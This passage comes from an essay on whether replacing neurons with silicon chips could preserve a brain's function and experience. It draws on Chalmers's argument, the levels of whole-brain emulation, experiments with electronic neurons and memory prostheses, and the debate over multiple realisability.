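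A brain has many organisations in this sense, because we can divide it into larger or smaller parts and distinguish more or fewer states of each part. At a very coarse grain, its two hemispheres probably form an organisation with two components. Chalmers uses "fine enough" to mean fine enough to determine the system's behavioural capacities and dispositions, including what it would do in situations that never arise. He thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient, "although a coarser level might also work".

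Chalmers ties the grain to behaviour because his argument needs the patient's judgements and reports to stay the same as chips replace neurons. If experience faded while they stayed the same, he argues, the patient would be rational and attentive and yet completely wrong about what the experience was like, which would be strange. If the chips were so crude that the patient began to complain of dim colours, the complaint would be correct and there would be nothing strange about it. Tying the grain to behaviour excludes such chips. Chalmers chose this grain to set up the argument, and had no independent evidence that consciousness depends on nothing finer.

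Taken literally, the clause permits a very coarse grain. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* retells Block's Blockhead thought experiment, in which a computer full of spreadsheets controls a human body by radio. At each moment the computer looks up the state of the body's senses in the open spreadsheet, reads off what the muscles should do next, and opens whichever sheet the entry specifies. Someone has filled in the sheets so that the body would behave in any circumstances exactly as it would have with its original brain.

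If we treat the whole computer as one component and group together any sheets that would lead to the same behaviour in all circumstances, we get an organisation that determines the body's dispositions. We can group the original brain's states in the same way. At this grain the brain and the spreadsheets have the same organisation, even though the spreadsheets do nothing that resembles perceiving or remembering.

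Pelczar, who holds that a system with the same input-output properties as a human brain has the same mental properties, whatever its internal wiring, would accept the consequence, but most functionalists would not. Chalmers works almost entirely with neurons, and in places his argument depends on them. For example, he says that a patient with some chips could not have secret new beliefs about going blind, because nothing in the patient's internal processing has changed. Matching behaviour alone would not guarantee that the processing stayed the same. The clause is therefore best read as a minimum. If consciousness depends on how a brain produces its behaviour, a duplicate could meet the minimum and still lack something that matters.

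Behaviour, too, can be described at a coarser or finer grain. "She says the right digits" is a coarse description of the woman's behaviour. A finer one would include her pauses, her typical mistakes, and how badly she does while repeating "the, the, the". Chips that made her picture the digits instead of rehearsing them might preserve her behaviour under the coarse description but not the finer one. Anyone who adopts Chalmers's clause needs to say how exactly the behaviour has to match, and an exact match would require much finer-grained chips.

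Chalmers says that if a silicon system does not duplicate the original organisation, his principle "does not even come into play". It therefore implies neither that experience would survive in a patient with such a system nor that it would be lost.

### The levels of brain emulation

Engineers who hope to copy brains face a similar choice. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a plan for making a software model of a particular person's brain. They distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which reproduces its internal causal workings at some suitable level. They list eleven levels, adapted from a scheme by John Fiala:

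1. Computational modules: high-level representations and what the system does with them.
2. Brain regions, each treated as a module, and the connections between them.
3. The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons over time.
4. Spikes, and the changing states of synapses.
5. Electrophysiology: ion channels, currents, voltages and the effects of modulation.
6. Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the products of metabolism.
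7. Concentrations of proteins, and how active each gene is.
8. The states of protein complexes.
9. Where in the cell those complexes are.
10. The positions or random behaviour of single molecules.
11. Quantum interactions.

The spike-count example falls between levels 3 and 4. The orexin neurons that Bechtel describes might require something closer to level 7.

An emulation can stop at a coarser level if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that larger-scale processes are not sensitive to the details of smaller-scale ones. A computer's logical operations don't depend on the exact currents in its circuits, so another computer can emulate it without modelling its electronics. Turbulence in a fluid has no such separation. In the earlier example, rate can be separated from timing for the cell that adds up spikes, but not for the cell that detects coincidences.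 Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has a suitable cut-off somewhere, and accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible without one.

They held a workshop in Oxford in 2007 and informally polled the participants about where the cut-off might be. The consensus appeared to be levels 4 to 6. Two people were more hopeful about coarser models, and two others thought elements from levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first.

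The participants in this poll were estimating what a working copy of a brain would need, so their answers should not be used as an estimate of the critical level. Sandberg and Bostrom made "mind emulation", in which the copy has the same kind of subjective experience as the original, a separate criterion of success and chose not to examine it. Randal Koene, one of the field's main advocates, later complained that the plan was incomplete even for making a working copy. In *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he said that it concentrated on recording the brain's structure and did not explicitly address system identification, the task of working out how an unknown system operates. He considered that task fundamental to any question about levels of detail.

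The more recent *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation relative to "a chosen level of biophysical detail" and describes the choice of necessary details as a central, unresolved question. Nobody knows how much difference it would make to leave out certain proteins, the glial cells that surround neurons, or the gap junctions that connect some cells directly. The report proposes experiments that would collect very detailed data on small animals, such as the nematode worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, to find out which details a faithful emulation needs. It too leaves questions about consciousness aside.

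Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, argue that a real system has no unique or inherent level of description. They also show that a modeller who has chosen a level still has many decisions to make, such as how many compartments to divide each neuron into, how long each time step should be, and how many bits to use for each number. Common computers use 64 bits, while some neural models work with eight or fewer. Modellers can't tell in advance whether shorter time steps would improve a model more than extra compartments, so two models at level 5 could lose quite different details.

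Linssen and Koene recommend judging these trade-offs with functional tests that compare the emulated person's skills and behaviour with the original's. They expect customers to choose different compromises between quality and cost. This is a reasonable way to design a product, and it may well reveal details that neuroscientists had wrongly dismissed. But like Chalmers's approach, it uses behaviour to choose the grain, so it has the same limitation. Preserving a detail that affected only experience would never improve a test score, so engineers who wanted to save money would remove it.

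### Hungry octopuses

The chip experiment assumes that a patient's psychology can stay the same while the brain changes. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that such claims often look plausible only because philosophers describe minds coarsely and brains finely.

Putnam suggested that humans and octopuses can share a state such as hunger despite having very different brains. Bechtel and Mundale point out that the hunger is different too, unless we describe it very abstractly. The two animals look for different foods, in different ways and under different conditions. Bechtel and Mundale say that if we ignore these differences and call both states hunger, we should be equally willing to ignore differences between the brains. Neuroscientists regularly do so. Korbinian Brodmann, who published a map of the cortex in 1909, studied 55 species of mammal and gave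 the same number to areas that he thought corresponded. Much of what researchers believe about human vision comes from studies of monkeys. Bechtel and Mundale expect similarities and differences in mental states to match those in brain activity if we describe both at the same grain, whether coarse or fine.

This is a useful warning about the chip patient, because "the same memory in a different material" combines a coarse description of her memory with a fine description of what her brain is made of. But Bechtel and Mundale's evidence is mostly about mammals, which have similar brains because they are related, and they limit their conclusion to organic life. Their evidence gives little reason to expect a match between a human and an octopus, and none to expect one between a neuron and a chip.

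It is also unclear what "the same grain" means. The philosophy blog post *What is “the grain problem”?* points out that vision, colour vision and three-colour vision form an obvious series of increasingly fine psychological properties, and asks what the corresponding series of biological properties is supposed to be. The maps give a partial answer. One description is finer than another if it divides the other's groups into smaller ones. On this definition, though, a psychological and a neural description have the same grain only if they group the brain's states identically. Mental kinds would then match neural kinds by definition, so the match would not be a discovery. If "the same grain" means something looser, such as a similar amount of detail, we need a further reason to expect the kinds to match.

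The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro among those who doubt that multiple realisability is widespread. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), they proposed a stricter test for it. Two things count as different realisations only if they belong to the same kind in one classification and to different kinds in another. The features that distinguish them must also be among those that make them members of the shared kind, and must amount to more than ordinary variation within it. In Shapiro's earlier example, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are not two realisations, because they remove the cork in the same way. A corkscrew with a simple lever and one with a pair of geared arms are better candidates, because they work differently.

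By this standard, the 17 trillion spike patterns are not 17 trillion realisations of one firing rate, because they differ only in the order of spikes and gaps, which doesn't affect the total. Similarly, if each chip combined its inputs by the same steps as the neuron it replaced, the woman would store her digits in the same network and by the same method as before. As far as her memory is concerned, the chips would be like the aluminium in the corkscrew. A device that produced her answers from an enormous table would have a much better claim to be a second realisation. Oddly, then, the more faithfully the surgeons copied her brain, the less their success would count as multiple realisation, even if no living neuron remained. The operation would still be philosophically interesting, because someone who thinks that experience requires living cells would still say that the change of material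 mattered.

Defenders of multiple realisability can reply that a mismatch of grain is often correct. The cell that adds up its inputs responds only to the total, so we explain its behaviour best by describing its input coarsely, while recognising that the patterns differ in detail. Hunger may be similar. If it explains why both people and octopuses look for food when they have gone without it, adding the details of each nervous system could make the explanation longer without improving it. This was also Fodor's reason for thinking that psychology can have its own laws. Bechtel and Mundale could accept much of this, since they hold that the right grain depends on the purpose of the comparison, and that functional descriptions remain important even if each mental state corresponds to activity in some brain area.

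The reply is convincing for kinds that we identify by their effects. We can check whether the adding cell ignores timing, and whether hungry animals of different species behave as the explanation predicts. A coarse description of pain could pass a similar check if it explained why creatures withdraw from injury and protect the injured part. It would then pick out a good kind for psychology, but that kind could still include both creatures that feel pain and creatures that only behave as if they did. So the best grain for explaining behaviour may be coarser than the critical level.

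Experimenters who want to test whether consciousness needs biology should therefore require a finer match than is needed to preserve psychology. The chips in the woman's memory circuits would have to reproduce which cells fire together, to within about a millisecond, and how the circuits respond to dopamine. Matching a cell's firing rate would be enough only if its timing had no effect on its targets and contributed to no rhythm that matters in a theory such as Prinz's. The chips could meet these requirements without containing dopamine, by tracking its concentration as a number and adjusting their responses accordingly.

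## What real replacements and models preserve, and how a match is checked

No surgeon has done what the thought experiment describes, but neuroscientists and engineers have replaced smaller parts of nervous systems, including single synapses, a neuron in a lobster's stomach circuit and a damaged connection in a rat's brain. They have also built models of neurons and brains that could in principle guide larger replacements. None of this work tested consciousness, but it gives examples of how closely a replacement can match a living part and what its makers leave out.

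### Electronic parts in living circuits

The lobster network in Bechtel's dopamine example is the stomatogastric ganglion, which crabs also have. One of its circuits, the pyloric circuit, produces a three-phase rhythm that repeats about every second and a half. The pyloric dilator (PD) neurons fire a burst of spikes, then the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron fires, then the pyloric (PY) neurons fire. The circuit is convenient for testing artificial parts because it has few neurons, experimenters have mapped its connections, and it keeps producing the rhythm in a dish.

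In *Interacting Biological and Electronic Neurons Generate Realistic Oscillatory Rhythms* (2000), Szücs and colleagues built an electronic neuron that reproduced the firing patterns of lobster pyloric neurons and connected it in both directions to living ones. Adding it restored the normal rhythm in living neurons that had lost it. This comes close to the first step in Chalmers's story, in which one artificial neuron joins a living circuit. But the match was in the timing of the bursts. The electronic neuron had no receptors for the chemicals that adjust a living circuit's activity, so dopamine in the dish would have changed the neurons around it without affecting it.

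A technique called dynamic clamp replaces a synapse or ion channel rather than a whole neuron. (Ion channels are the pores through which charged atoms enter and leave the cell.) A computer reads a living neuron's voltage through an electrode, calculates the current that the synapse or channel would produce at that voltage, and injects that current into the cell. According to *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering*, researchers began connecting living cells to model neurons this way in the early 1990s, and the electrodes limited them to one or a few living cells at a time.

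*Intrinsic noise reveals the stability of a neuronal network* describes experiments of this kind on 11 California spiny lobsters. The experimenters calculated the current that would oppose the natural signal from the LP neuron to a PD neuron. They could cancel or even reverse the synapse's effect by adjusting the strength of this current. An artificial synapse like this matches a real one in its effect on the receiving cell's voltage, but it releases no transmitter and doesn't grow stronger or weaker with use unless someone programs it to.

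### Chips fitted to single neurons

A chip that replaced a particular neuron would need to respond as that neuron does. In *Optimal solid state neurons*, Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019) designed silicon circuits for this purpose, with parts that correspond to the main types of ion channel. They injected an erratic current into a neuron from a rat's hippocampus and recorded its voltage. A computer used 940 milliseconds of the recording to estimate the settings that would make the circuit behave like the cell. The team then predicted how the cell would respond over the next two seconds, and to other currents not used in the fitting. They did the same with a brain-stem neuron that helps control breathing.

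Across 60 patterns of current, the predicted and recorded voltages agreed by 94 to 97 per cent. The spikes agreed much less well. On a measure of how many coincided, the hippocampal model scored 29 per cent in one test and 43 per cent in another, and the respiratory model scored 71 and 56 per cent.

Both sets of figures can be right because of how the first one works. Abu-Hassan and colleagues took the typical size of the error (its root mean square), divided it by the full height of the voltage swings, and subtracted the result from 100 per cent. Suppose that a neuron fires twice in one second, and that each spike lasts a millisecond. A chip matches its voltage perfectly except that it puts both spikes in the wrong place. The chip is then wrong for four milliseconds out of 1,000, twice because it misses a real spike and twice because it adds a false one. If the error each time is the full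 height of a spike, the typical error is

√(4/1,000) ≈ 0.063,

so the voltages agree by about 94 per cent even though no spikes coincide. The cell that adds up its inputs, in the example of ten spikes in a tenth of a second, would accept this chip. The cell that detects coincidences would not.

Another limit is that Abu-Hassan and colleagues compared the living cells with the equations for their circuit. They had checked those equations against a physical chip, but a simpler one with three types of channel. They also injected the current straight into the cell body and modelled the neuron as a single compartment, leaving out channels found mainly in the far dendrites. In a living brain most signals arrive at the dendrites, and the team acknowledged that a chip receiving those signals would need at least a second compartment.

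They also observed that a living neuron does not reproduce its own response exactly. When they injected the same steady current into it repeatedly, random fluctuations shifted its spikes. It would be unreasonable to require a chip to match a neuron more closely than the neuron matches itself.

Some newer devices aim at a less specific match. *Low-Power Memristor for Neuromorphic Computing* describes an artificial neuron made from a single memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. It accumulates input, leaks some of it away, fires at a threshold and recovers within a millisecond. In *Constructing Artificial Neurons with Functional Parameters Comprehensively Matching Biological Values* (2025), Fu and colleagues reported a device whose signals had about the same voltage, energy and timing as those of living neurons. It also responded to chemicals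 in its surroundings and could process signals from a living cell. The chemical response goes beyond the 2019 work, because it might preserve some of the modulation that purely electrical chips leave out. But a device with values typical of neurons may still not respond as one particular neuron does.

### A deep network in place of a neuron

The dendrites that Abu-Hassan and colleagues left out account for much of what a cortical neuron does with its inputs. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured how much by training artificial neural networks to imitate a very detailed computer model of a large cell from a rat's cortex. The model had branching dendrites and 12 types of ion channel in each compartment. They fed it random patterns of input, recorded its spikes and voltage, and looked for a network that could predict both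 to the millisecond.

A network with a single hidden unit was enough to imitate a much simpler model neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. The detailed cell needed a network with seven layers and 128 channels per layer. When the team removed the cell's NMDA receptors, which respond to transmitter only if the voltage around them is already high enough, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units imitated it about as well. So most of the extra complexity came from these receptors, which make the effect of one synapse depend on activity at neighbouring synapses.

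The seven-layer network accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the cell's voltage. For predicting spikes, it scored 0.991 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one millisecond in which the cell spiked and one in which it didn't, the network's output is higher for the first 99.1 per cent of the time.

This is impressive, but silent milliseconds vastly outnumber spikes, so even a low error rate produces many false spikes. In the test with the simple neuron, where the score was higher still, Beniaguev and colleagues chose a threshold at which the network wrongly marked 0.2 per cent of the silent milliseconds as spikes. That is about two false spikes per second, nearly as many as the 2.1 real spikes the neuron fired per second. Many of the false spikes may have been within a few milliseconds of a real one, and whether that is accurate enough depends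 on the cells downstream.

A chip that ran this network would preserve the relation between a neuron's inputs and outputs but change the steps between them. Signals in the neuron combine on the branches of its dendritic tree, while in the network they pass through seven layers of arithmetic. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* gives the network's size as 9.2 million adjustable values. Training fitted the network to the neuron's output, not to the steps inside the dendrites. Beniaguev and colleagues add that a much smaller network might do equally well, and that their method could have failed to find it. If such a network exists, at least two quite different sets of steps would match the same cell.

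A patient with such chips would have the same network as before if we describe each neuron only by how it turns inputs into outputs. If the description also includes what happens inside each neuron, the patient's information processing would have changed. Under a theory in which consciousness depends on processing inside dendrites, the replacement would therefore change the relevant computation as well as the biology.

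### The memory prosthesis

A group that included Theodore Berger, Dong Song and Robert Hampson worked on a larger scale, trying to replace a connection between two parts of the hippocampus. Area CA3 sends signals to area CA1, and both are involved in forming memories. The group's model uses the recorded spikes of some CA3 neurons to predict which CA1 neurons should fire, and when. Electrodes in CA1 then deliver pulses in the predicted pattern.

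*Memory Prosthesis* reports a test in rats with chemical damage to the connection. The rats had learned a task in which they had to remember an earlier choice and then make a different one. They succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with the device and less than half the time without it. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) reports a more modest test by the same group, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. Stimulation with the model's patterns improved their memory for images by 37 per cent in one test and 35 per cent in another. The patients kept their own CA3 and CA1 neurons throughout, so the device added pulses to a working circuit without replacing any of it.

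Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) followed this up with 14 patients. For each patient, they worked out one fixed four-second pattern of pulses for each of five kinds of image, such as animals and tools, instead of predicting CA1's activity from moment to moment. They then compared later recognition with and without the pulses for each patient and each kind of image. Memory changed significantly in 22.4 per cent of these combinations, and improvements outnumbered losses by nearly two to one. Among patients with impaired memory and stimulation on both sides of the brain, it changed in 37.9 per cent, and improvements outnumbered losses by more than four to one. The team described the accuracy of the patterns as low.

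A fixed pattern does not change with CA3's activity, so it cannot reproduce CA3's normal influence on CA1. It still improved some patients' memory, so a better score on a memory test is poor evidence that a device has copied the process it is helping.

The pulses were also coarse. One electrode can pick up several neurons, so Roeder and colleagues calculated the patterns for each electrode channel, not for each neuron. They also left at least 50 milliseconds between pulses on the same channel. A channel could therefore deliver only two pulses in a tenth of a second, too few to faithfully replace the neuron that fired ten times in that period.

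Later publications make cautious claims about the work's progress. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory*, from the same laboratories, states that a true prosthesis must replace the hippocampus's output, not merely bypass the damage. A recent review, *Advances in neuroprostheses*, calls current approaches to memory "still largely exploratory".

### A fly's wiring diagram

The largest models keep even less detail about each cell. In *A Drosophila Computational Brain Model Reveals Sensorimotor Processing* (2024), Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 neurons of an adult fruit fly. They took the connections from a connectome, a map of which neurons form synapses with which, and used predictions of each neuron's transmitter to decide whether it excited or inhibited its targets. Every simulated neuron followed the same rule, adding up its inputs and firing when the total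 reached a threshold. When the team activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and help start feeding.

The model matched the fly in its wiring and in some of the pathways that signals follow. It left out neuromodulators, gap junctions, and the differences in shape and ion channels that make neurons respond differently from one another. Its success suggests that wiring alone explains a good deal about how a taste leads to feeding. The omitted details may still matter, because the tests mostly concerned which neurons become active and could easily have missed a detail that affects timing or the influence of hunger.

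### Twenty million circuits

All these projects judged a match by its results under a limited range of conditions. A good result might seem to show that the parts behind it are roughly right as well. Astrid Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) gave strong reasons to doubt this in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*. (Astrid Prinz is a neuroscientist and a different person from Jesse Prinz, the philosopher who proposed the difference-maker test.)

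They simulated a simplified pyloric circuit with three model neurons, one each for the PD, LP and PY groups, and seven synapses. They had five versions of the PD neuron, five of the LP neuron and six of the PY neuron, which makes 150 combinations of cells. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths and the other three any of six, which makes 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations of synapses. They ran all 20,250,000 circuits that these cells and synapses could form.

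About four million circuits, or 20 per cent, fired in the right order. The team also measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, and kept only the circuits that fell within the normal range on all 15. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total, which still included all 150 combinations of cells. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength in the tested range, from no effect to strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed.

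Even this standard was rather loose, because healthy lobsters differ. One cycle, for example, normally took from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds. So the team chose one medium-speed circuit and looked for others that came within 10 per cent of it on all 15 measures. They found 633, and the strengths of most synapses in this group still varied over the whole range. An engineer guessing synapse strengths from the rhythm could have been wrong about most of them.

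In the circuits that produced a matching rhythm, the synapse from LP to PY was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters, and the rhythm's speed depended largely on which version of the PD neuron the circuit contained. Matching the output can therefore determine some of the finer details while leaving others almost completely open, and we need to study the circuit itself to learn which.

In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether a database of models can show how real animals build their circuits, since an animal might use only a small part of the range that works in a simulation. This is a fair objection to a claim about lobsters, but it matters less here because a replacement chip comes from a factory and could have any settings its makers thought good enough, including ones that no lobster has ever had. Living cells also vary. Astrid Prinz and colleagues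 cite measurements in which the same identified neuron had several times as many channels of one type in some animals as in others. More recent simulations show the same pattern. In one set of model circuits in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, all with closely matched timing, seven of the 15 settings spanned more than 94 per cent of their allowed range.

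### Heating and rewiring

Circuits that look alike may behave differently when disturbed. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls these hidden differences "cryptic". In its example, injecting a pulse of current into one neuron of a rhythmic circuit shifts the rhythm by an amount that depends on how strongly the neurons are connected. The strength of those connections may not be apparent from the undisturbed rhythm.

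Heat is a useful disturbance because it speeds up different channels and synapses by different amounts. *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation and modulation* describes an experiment that used dynamic clamp to connect two living crab neurons so that each inhibited the other and they took turns firing. This alternation can arise in two ways. In an "escape" circuit, the silent neuron recovers enough to fire despite the inhibition, and then silences its partner. In a "release" circuit, the active neuron's activity declines until it stops inhibiting its partner, which can then fire.

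At normal temperatures, both kinds of circuit alternated regularly. When the experimenters warmed them, the escape circuits tended to keep going, while the release circuits tended to fail. Adding a current that mimics a neuromodulator's effect restored the rhythm in release circuits but made little difference to escape circuits. Warming the circuits and adding the current therefore revealed a difference that their normal rhythm alone did not.

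Tang and colleagues had reported something similar in complete pyloric circuits in *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes* (2012). Rhythms from different crabs looked much alike at ordinary temperatures but broke down in different ways at high temperatures.

Evolution has produced a comparable case in two sea slugs, *Melibe leonina* and *Dendronotus iris*, which both swim by bending from side to side. *Melibe*'s swimming circuit has eight identified neurons, according to *Error Function Optimization to Compare Neural Activity and Train Blended Rhythmic Networks*. *Dendronotus* has corresponding neurons but connects some of them differently. Akira Sakurai and Paul Katz rewired these circuits by blocking some natural synapses with a drug and using dynamic clamp to supply artificial ones. They found that neurons from one species could produce a swimming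 rhythm with connections like those of the other.

Someone watching the two slugs swim would have no reason to suspect the difference. The difference matters when the drug is given, because blocking a synapse can stop the rhythm only in a circuit that relies on that synapse. Similarly, the woman with chips in her memory circuits might remember telephone numbers as well as before until a medicine or a fever affected her in a new way.

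### How to check a chip

These experiments suggest a procedure for checking a replacement part:

1. State the level at which the part should match.
2. State how large a mismatch is acceptable.
3. State the conditions under which the match should hold.
4. Disturb the system within those conditions, and compare its response with that of the original.

For the woman's memory circuits, the level of description has to include joint spike timing and the response to dopamine. Before removing a neuron, the surgeons could give a chip the same inputs, leave its output disconnected, and compare that output with the neuron's. They should report how many spikes coincide, because the 2019 chips show that an overall voltage score can look excellent even when many spikes occur at the wrong time.

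The acceptable mismatch should be based on the neuron's own variability. The surgeons could give the neuron the same input a hundred times, measure how much its responses vary, and require that the chip differ from the neuron by no more than that. They would also need to check that the chips' responses vary in a similar way to the neurons'. Two living neurons with a common input might fluctuate together, whereas two chips with independent noise would not, and testing one cell at a time would not reveal this difference.

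Small errors can build up when there are many chips. Suppose each chip passes on a signal correctly 99 per cent of the time. A signal passing through ten chips in a row then arrives correctly about 90 per cent of the time, and one passing through a hundred arrives correctly about 37 per cent of the time. This estimate is pessimistic, because real circuits send signals along many routes at once and may correct some errors. Even so, a tolerance suitable for the first chip may be too generous for the thousandth. The tolerance should also depend on what is being copied. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* found that the rhythm in a model of the pyloric circuit survived errors in the strength of synapses better than errors in the neurons' own channels.

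The test conditions should go beyond everyday ones, and might include fever, sleep, fright, alcohol, and any drugs the woman may need. Astrid Prinz and colleagues suggested that requiring their model circuits to work under a variety of neuromodulators could rule out many that had passed. The engineers should design the chip without using data from at least some of these conditions, so that the test shows whether the chip works as the neuron does and not merely whether it fits the data they used.

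The surgeons also have to monitor the neurons they leave in place. Living neurons adjust their channels and synapses to keep their activity near its usual level, and they may do this when a chip replaces a neighbour. If the woman's memory suffers at first and recovers a month later, it has recovered because her remaining neurons have changed, not because the chips have improved. Her brain may now do the same job in a different way. She would benefit, but the experiment was supposed to keep every level of description above the biology the same. The surgeons should therefore test the circuit straight after the operation and again later, and measure the living neurons as well as the chips.

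### What checking leaves open

A repeatable failure larger than the tolerance on any of these tests shows a mismatch, but a chip that passes them all may still differ from the neuron under some untested condition. There are too many conditions to test them all. Cortical neurons have thousands of inputs. Even with only ten, each of which could either spike or not spike in each of 100 milliseconds, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible input patterns, or about 1 followed by 301 zeros.

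If a chip passes all of 3,000 randomly chosen tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail fewer than about one in 1,000 tests of the same kind. That is a good result for one chip, but in a circuit of 100,000 such chips, a hundred might still be failing at any moment. The calculation also applies only to conditions like those in the sample, so passing every test at normal body temperature is very little evidence that the chip would work during a fever.

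Knowing how a chip works can give us more reason to trust it than the number of tests it has passed. A chip that stored the right answer to every test and did something arbitrary otherwise would pass them all, but we would not trust it once we had looked inside. We might trust a chip that combined its inputs by the same steps as the neuron, because we could explain why it should also succeed in cases that nobody had tried. That explanation would depend on our theory of how neurons work, so a mistake in the theory could lead to a mistake in the chip. Engineers who thought of neurons as electrical switches would have built chips that did not respond to dopamine, and they would probably not have thought to test for a response.

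There may also be differences that no test of this type can detect. Every test measures something, such as a spike, a voltage or a spoken digit. If a neuron and a chip differed in a way that never affected any of these, whatever the experimenters did to them, both would pass the same tests. The experimenters could find the difference by examining the two directly, and they already know of many differences, since one contains proteins and the other contains silicon. But they cannot determine from any test result whether such a difference belongs to the woman's information processing, because that depends on the level of description they have chosen.

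## Whether a finer match is possible in another material

Engineers could replace a chip that is too coarse with a finer one. If the woman's chips kept her firing rates but lost her spike timing, they could build chips that kept the timing too. They could then add the effects of the dendrites, the response to each neuromodulator, and whatever else turned out to be missing. But some philosophers and neuroscientists think a part that did everything a neuron does would have to be a neuron or something very like one. If they are right, the surgeons could never change the biology and keep everything at the higher levels the same.

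### Duplicates and degrees

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, objects to the idea of a perfect functional duplicate. At a fine enough grain, two systems always differ in what they do. A process may take a millisecond longer in one, or two processes may be slightly less well synchronised. These differences are easy to overlook with computers, because Microsoft Word is the same program on a fast machine and a slow one. In a brain, some details of timing clearly affect what happens next. He concludes that there are only degrees of functional similarity, and that it makes no sense to ask how closely a "perfect" duplicate must match the original's timing.

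That point is conceptual, but his next premise is empirical. He expects small differences to accumulate inside the brain and in behaviour as chips replace neurons. If he is right, the patient does not behave exactly as before, and Chalmers loses his reason for thinking that experience must stay the same.

Chalmers had already argued in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that, because neurons vary in their own responses, an artificial part only has to stay within the same range of variation.

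Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons change as a result of their own activity, so comparing single operations misses effects that build up. Some invented numbers show what he means. Suppose each use of a synapse strengthens it by 0.1 per cent on average, with random variation of about the same size. A chip strengthens its artificial synapse by 0.11 per cent. On any one use, the chip's error is a tenth of the natural variation. After 1,000 uses, the random variations have partly cancelled out and leave a spread of about

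0.1% × √1,000 ≈ 3%.

The chip's error has always been in the same direction, however, and its synapse is now stronger than the original's would have been by a factor of

(1.0011 / 1.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.105,

or about 10 per cent. The chip stayed within the band at every step and still left it in the long run.

So Godfrey-Smith is right that matching single responses isn't enough. But the fault in this chip is a bias, which engineers could look for and remove. A chip with small random errors and no bias would differ from the neuron no more than the neuron's own behavior could have varied through noise. The chip has to stay within that range of variation over its whole history, and this argument doesn't show that silicon can't do so.

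### Brain waves in flies

Godfrey-Smith also makes a positive case for biology. Nervous systems combine two kinds of activity. Cells signal to specific cells across synapses, and large groups of cells produce rhythms, the brain waves that an EEG picks up from the scalp. These rhythms depend largely on ions crossing membranes in amounts too small to set off a spike. He draws on Bruno van Swinderen's experiments on fruit flies, which suggest that such rhythms are connected with attention.

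In an experiment published in 2003, researchers moved a shape across a fly's field of view and recorded a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second and a slower wave in its brain. The faster rhythm, unlike the slower wave, was sensitive to the object's shape, changed with reward, and became much weaker in a sleep-like state. In 2020, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates, so they could tell which object a fly was attending to from the flicker in its brain activity. Flies usually prefer the larger object. After the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the smaller one attractive, the flies attended to it more often, and the faster rhythm synchronized with its flicker.

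These results are good evidence of a link between the rhythm and attention, even in a brain of about 200,000 neurons. But the experimenters changed what the fly found rewarding, not the rhythm, so the rhythm might accompany attention without helping to produce it. The further claim that felt experience depends on combining such rhythms with synaptic signals is a conjecture, as Godfrey-Smith says. Block has asked him why the flicker of electric lights, which might disturb brain rhythms, doesn't have more obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open.

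As far as Godfrey-Smith knows, ordinary computers have nothing like these rhythms. A chip in the woman's brain might still contribute to them. If it reproduced only the neuron's spikes, it would leave a gap in the rhythms around it, but engineers could add an electrode that passed the neuron's weaker currents into the surrounding fluid. Godfrey-Smith thinks an artificial system could perhaps be conscious without being alive, provided its hardware physically produced large-scale patterns like the brain's rather than merely calculating them.

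### Everything a neuron does

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that Putnam's bet on multiple realisability looked good only because philosophers had too simple a picture of what brains do. We can set out her argument in four premises:

1. What makes something a mental state is its place in a functional organisation.
2. Neurons do many things that affect this organisation besides firing, and the same processes often serve several purposes.
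3. Each of these jobs limits which materials could do it, and all of them together limit the choice further.
4. No material very different from living tissue could do them all.

The first premise is functionalism, which Cao accepts and no experiment could establish. The second is empirical, and a lot of evidence supports it. A dendrite can produce a local spike and release transmitter nearby with little or no effect on the rest of the cell. Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, directly control some behaviour in fruit flies, including startle responses. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Even exchanging one molecule for a similar one may not be harmless. Neurons have receptors for both adenosine and guanosine, whose effects only partly overlap.

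Colour illustrates the third premise. The brain's greyish-pink colour is not one of its functions, so it doesn't matter to a functionalist. Yet Cao thinks that probably no collection of green materials could do exactly what a brain does. If so, the laws of nature rule out a green functional duplicate, even though being green would not by itself stop something from having a mind.

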